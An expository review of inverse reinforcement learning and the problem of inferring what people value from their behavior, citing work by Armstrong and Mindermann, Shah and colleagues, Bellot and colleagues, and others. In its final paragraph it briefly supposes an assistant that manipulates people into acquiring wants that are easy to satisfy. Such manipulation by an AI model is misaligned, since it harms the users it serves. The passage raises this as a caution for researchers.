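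The method also assumes that the experts are nearly optimal. If the doctors in the example really were wrong a quarter of the time, the adjustments would attribute their mistakes to missing information. Someone has to decide whether to trust the doctors or the records, because the same treatment choices could result from either mistakes or missing information.

### Agents who are still learning

A person new to a film service may try a dozen genres before discovering that they love thrillers. An observer who treats those early choices as settled preferences will misread what the person likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer while the agent is still finding out what it likes.

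They first assumed only that the agent's average shortfall from the best action shrinks toward zero, which computer scientists call *no regret*. An observer can then choose actions fairly well by copying the agent's last choice. If rewards are between 0 and 1, her total shortfall is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the agent's. But she can't learn the rewards of the other actions. If the agent takes the same action every time, the others might be equally good or worthless, and no algorithm can determine which.

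The observer has a better chance of inferring the reward when the agent chooses actions with probabilities exponential in her reward estimates, and those estimates approach the true reward. The observer can then estimate rewards from the logarithms of the action frequencies. If the agent learns quickly enough, her total error grows only like the square root of time, so the average error shrinks toward zero.

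Rare actions weaken this result too. The bound divides the errors by the probability of the rarest action, because a small error in a tiny frequency changes its logarithm a lot. If the agent takes one action only once in a thousand choices, this makes the bound about 1,000 times larger. The bound also applies only after the agent has taken every action at least once.

### How much pessimism is justified?

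The pessimistic and optimistic theorems are compatible because they consider different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues show that a small mistake about the discount factor causes a limited error in the reward, but they consider only a restricted family of rewards in which one fits. Skalse and Abate show that no such limit exists when any reward is allowed.

The optimistic results seem to be the better guide for a few familiar features that vary often in the records. A taxi driver chooses between left and right turns all day, so a modest bias in the model probably won't ruin an estimate of how many seconds a left turn is worth. The pessimistic results matter more for a machine that optimizes the recovered reward freely, because it may seek out situations that are rare in the records. These results matter most when the agent's mistakes are systematic, as Alice's are.

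Better models of people can make inferred rewards more accurate. Skalse and Abate report in their review of related work that Chan and colleagues found large errors in inferred rewards when the model of the agent was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved. According to Hong and colleagues, Chan's group also found that a person's reward can be easier to infer than an optimal agent's if the person's bias is known. However, learning the bias is difficult.

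*Supervised Reward Inference (2025)* describes research that first uses tasks with known rewards to estimate how randomly a person chooses or what the person wrongly believes about the environment. In the red-light example, a simulator with a known fine for running lights could distinguish the driver's inattention from indifference. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes when the stakes are real.

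More data won't correct a fixed mistake about the agent. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics (2026)* reaches a similar result for rewards a system learns from people's comparisons between options. An error in the system's beliefs about the hidden state biases the reward, and the paper's upper bound on that bias scales with the square root of the belief error.

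Sometimes a recovered reward only has to be as good as the agent's own behavior. In an appendix to their work on choosing environments, Villin and colleagues consider an expert who acts as if soft-optimal for a slightly wrong reward. They prove that the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert would, apart from the usual estimation error. That may be enough for an engineer who wants a robot to match a skilled driver. But the proof assumes that the same slightly wrong reward explains the expert's behavior in every environment, so it doesn't cover a driver who occasionally fails to notice a red light.

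Even correct predictions in new situations may not reveal what someone values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment became available, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. A model in which Bob values smoking would predict his behavior in many circumstances. An assistant that used this model to infer what he wants might keep offering him cigarettes.

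## Can behavior alone settle what someone values?

Suppose an observer could predict everything a person would do in every possible situation, including choices nobody has ever faced. She would learn nothing from more records of the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that she still could not work out what the person wants without assuming something about how the person turns wants into actions.

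### One driver, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. To explain a policy π, the observer needs a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

Any reward at all can be part of such a pair, because there is a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Other pairs look more like real explanations. Take the soft-optimal driver who values the three bakery routes at 0, 0.834 and 1.668 and favors better routes. His choices equally fit a driver who values them at 0, −0.834 and −1.668 and favors *worse* routes to exactly the same degree. In general, let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R. Then

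(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so the two pairs predict the same actions everywhere. (The paper's policies involve no randomness, but the minus signs cancel in the same way.) Watching the driver on other road networks doesn't help this time, because the anti-rational driver behaves identically on all of them.

Three stranger pairs also fit any policy. The driver may want nothing and act purely from habit. He may get a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and always pick the best option. Or he may get −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and always pick the worst option. The second pair implies that if the driver ran a red light because he didn't notice it, he wanted to run it.

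If an assistant can't rule out either R or −R, any plan it chooses will fall short of the best plan under at least one of them by at least half the difference between the best and worst plans. This is because the best plan under one reward is the worst under the other, so any plan's shortfalls under the two rewards add up to the full difference. For example, when the full difference is 1.668, always choosing the middle route falls 0.834 short under either reward.

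### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

We can turn a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn that into a program for any of the three strange pairs. So the programs for the strange pairs are at most a few lines longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits. The anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one, since a program that looks for the smallest value needn't be longer than one that looks for the largest.

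These comparisons depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation of the driver in a single character, but they would need to know that explanation first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, affects how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is only a conjecture, but the main conclusion requires only that simplicity not favor loving bakeries over hating them.

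### What we know about people

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behavior alone.

I find this reply convincing against the anti-rational driver, because we can assume without proof that commuters don't hate arriving at work. But shared assumptions help less with details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

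Research on biases does not fully solve this, because whether someone looks biased can depend on the model used to analyze their behavior. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) discusses experiments in which people learn from feedback. Fitting a standard model of trial-and-error learning to their choices suggests that they give too much weight to good news and to evidence that they chose well. Fitting the same model to a simulated agent that uses Bayesian inference produces the same apparent biases.

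A known bias can even make wants easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Learning biases from known goals

Another reply is to learn people's mistakes from tasks with known goals, like the simulator with a fine for running red lights, and apply that knowledge to other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated agents in random mazes. Some agents planned well, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type had a version with random noise and one without.

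The researchers trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning in 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more. Planning with the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum reward, averaged over all twelve agents. The average was 79.7% when they trained the same kind of network to assume noisy rationality and 67.0% when they trained it to assume perfect rationality.

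They concluded that using an approximate neural planner loses far more than this benefit gains. Their detailed results are more favorable to learning. An exact planner that assumed near-rational choice beat the learned one on all six agents without noise, but it lost on five of the six noisy agents, sometimes earning less than 10% of the maximum, and averaged only 71.9% overall.

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted actions in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls. The table shows their results for the agent that planned perfectly.

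| Method | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Neural planner, assumes perfect rationality | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Neural planner, learned from known goals | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near rationality | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted best recovered a nearly worthless reward, while the best reward came from the method that predicted worst. High accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good. When the researchers learned the planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner raised the reward earned from 2.6% to 88.5% but made the predictions worse. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

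*Supervised Reward Inference* trains on examples of behavior paired with known rewards and scores close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark, but it requires new behavior to come from the same distribution as the examples. Shah and colleagues likewise assume that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, and they acknowledge that people may have different biases in different tasks.

In professional tennis, the player's goal is known. Rawat and Rust explain that it is reasonable to give a server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, so researchers can estimate what servers believe about the effects of different serves. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, found that most elite servers could significantly raise their chance of winning by choosing different serve directions. Without the assumption about the goal, the same records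 would fit players who simply like serving the way they do.

### Assuming less

A modeler might not need a full theory of human error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. Each limit rules out some rewards, and adding demonstrators can only shrink the remaining set. A strict enough limit excludes the anti-rational explanation, under which the demonstrator does as badly as possible.

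The limits have to come from outside the data, and the guarantees assume they are correct. If a limit is too strict, it may exclude the true reward without any warning. The set of compatible rewards never becomes empty, because a reward that is the same for every action is compatible with any behavior.

Weaker assumptions about behavior also limit what an observer can infer. An observer of the no-regret learner described by Abdel Sadek and colleagues can identify a good action but can't tell how much worse the others are. That might be enough to recommend a film, but not to estimate how much risk a patient would accept to avoid pain.

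### The same problem with beliefs

Behavior also depends on beliefs. A driver who never takes the bridge may dislike bridges or may think this one is always jammed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much an observer can infer when the agent's goal is known but its beliefs about the world are not.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximize the chance of recovery. The observer knows how often patients recover under each treatment and knows that the AI's beliefs about these effects are correct. The hospital then gives every patient a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at a level that 40% of them already had. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen but imply different choices.

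| Situation | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug | 40% | 60% | B |
| After it, according to one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| After it, according to the other | 80% | 40% | A |

The models make different predictions for the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. Nobody has seen how those patients respond at the new level, so the AI could predict any response.

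The records still limit what the AI can believe. Among patients who already had that blood pressure, half recover with A and all recover with B. These patients contribute 20 percentage points to A's overall recovery rate and 40 to B's. The other patients could add anywhere from 0 to 60 points to either rate. So the AI must believe that A's rate is between 20% and 80%, and that B's is between 40% and 100%. B's advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 points, a range too wide for the observer to predict the choice. If more than two thirds of patients had naturally been at that level, with the same recovery rates among them, B's advantage would be positive across the whole range and the observer could predict B.

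Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of bound is the best possible from such records. The bound gets wider if the AI pursues something that only resembles recovery. If its measure of success agrees with at least 90% of actual recoveries, the range for B's advantage grows to between −64 and +82 points. If everyone knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

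This problem is easier than inferring wants. Watching the AI after the hospital introduces the second drug would show which treatment it picks, and records from related experiments can narrow the possibilities beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every such experiment.

### Choice, motive and welfare

Even if some assumption leaves only one reward, that reward could be a *summary* of the person's choices, a *motive*, or a description of their *welfare*. A summary is a compact set of numbers from which we can reproduce the choices. A motive is a quantity that drives them. Welfare is what is good for the person or what they would endorse on reflection, and it can differ from motive, as when someone goes on hunger strike for a cause. The multipliers in the forecasting game are a summary, and a good fit doesn't show that they are also a motive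 or a description of welfare.

Some people think a summary of behavior is all we need. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Bellot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever is going on in their heads. On a strong version of this view, having a goal is just behaving in a way that is best predicted by attributing that goal.

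In economics, Paul Samuelson's theory of *revealed preference* similarly derives preferences from choices by assuming that people choose rationally. This assumption has testable consequences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a set of inequalities that hold exactly when choices across several environments fit some utility function and some cost of paying attention. When the inequalities hold, they yield a range of possible utility functions. Relying on choices also discourages experts from replacing people's preferences with their own.

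I think the defenders are right about pure prediction. Whether we describe the driver as pursuing bakeries or as failing to avoid them is a matter of convention, because the forecasts are identical. But if someone builds an assistant to give the driver more of what he wants, the choice of description determines whether it steers him toward bakeries or away from them.

The simplest reason not to treat a summary of someone's behavior as their motive is that people make mistakes. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model that assumes the wrong bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

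An addicted person's choices can conflict. Someone may pay for a clinic in the morning and buy the drug in the evening. A model could predict both choices perfectly, and the craving may be a real motive, but a helper couldn't tell from either fact which choice to support. Milder conflicts are common. For example, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when day 30 arrives, they take the $100 instead of waiting another day.

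Regret is evidence that a choice went against what the person cares about, but it isn't proof, because people also regret sensible bets that happened to lose. A helper would want to know whether the person regrets the decision or only its outcome.

These cases are why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that optimizing a learned reward is not welfare analysis unless the reward has a "structural interpretation". Even a correct theory of what drives choices would reveal only a person's motives, which can differ from their values, as with the smoker who expects to relapse.

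### What evidence would help

Different evidence supports each further claim, and each kind can mislead.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is a motive | Choices change as predicted when someone alters the options or the information | A different motive may predict the same changes |
| The reward is a motive | Tasks with known goals reveal the person's typical mistakes | People may make different mistakes elsewhere |
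| The reward is a motive | The agent's internal process computes and uses it | We may misread what the parts represent |
| The person endorses it | The person says so | Answers depend on wording and question order |
| The person endorses it | The choice survives reflection and better information | A persuasive adviser may have steered the reflection |
| It is good for the person | Health, income or satisfaction improves | Someone must decide which outcomes matter |

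Interventions are most informative when they distinguish between explanations. If a driver avoids the middle route, telling him that the level crossing there has closed for good tests whether the crossing was the reason. An experimenter could also check whether he had noticed the crossing. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to infer what an agent pays attention to from its actions. They applied it to simulated agents in real driving scenarios, so we don't yet know how well it would work on people.

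When an action fits more than one set of values, evidence about the reasoning behind it can show which set is right. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may infer from his confidence that his cards are better, and call to flatter him by letting him win. If we could inspect her reasoning, we might find that she calculates from the cards, which would suggest she wants the money. This inference depends on correctly identifying what each part of her reasoning represents, which is much harder for a brain than for a short program with labeled variables.

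The impossibility argument also applies to asking Alice what she values, because her answer is another action, and an observer who could predict all her behavior would already know what she would say. Her answer is useful only if we also assume something about when people are honest and understand themselves. This assumption is often reasonable, and we can check some of it, for instance by asking the questions again in a different order.

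How people control their own future choices is also evidence of what they value. One of the simulated agents in the mazes takes a longer, more dangerous path because it predicts that it would give in to a small reward on the short one. If a person did this, it would be good evidence of which choice they endorse. The detour would be hard to explain if they simply wanted whatever they end up taking.

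Interventions can also change what a person appears to want. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative ad may have acquired a new preference, or the ad may have overridden an old one, and the purchase looks the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an assistant thinks there is even a small chance that the new want is genuine, it may expect to do better by creating wants that are easy to satisfy. An assistant that learns from people's reactions therefore needs some way to judge which influences on them are legitimate, and the reactions alone can't provide it.
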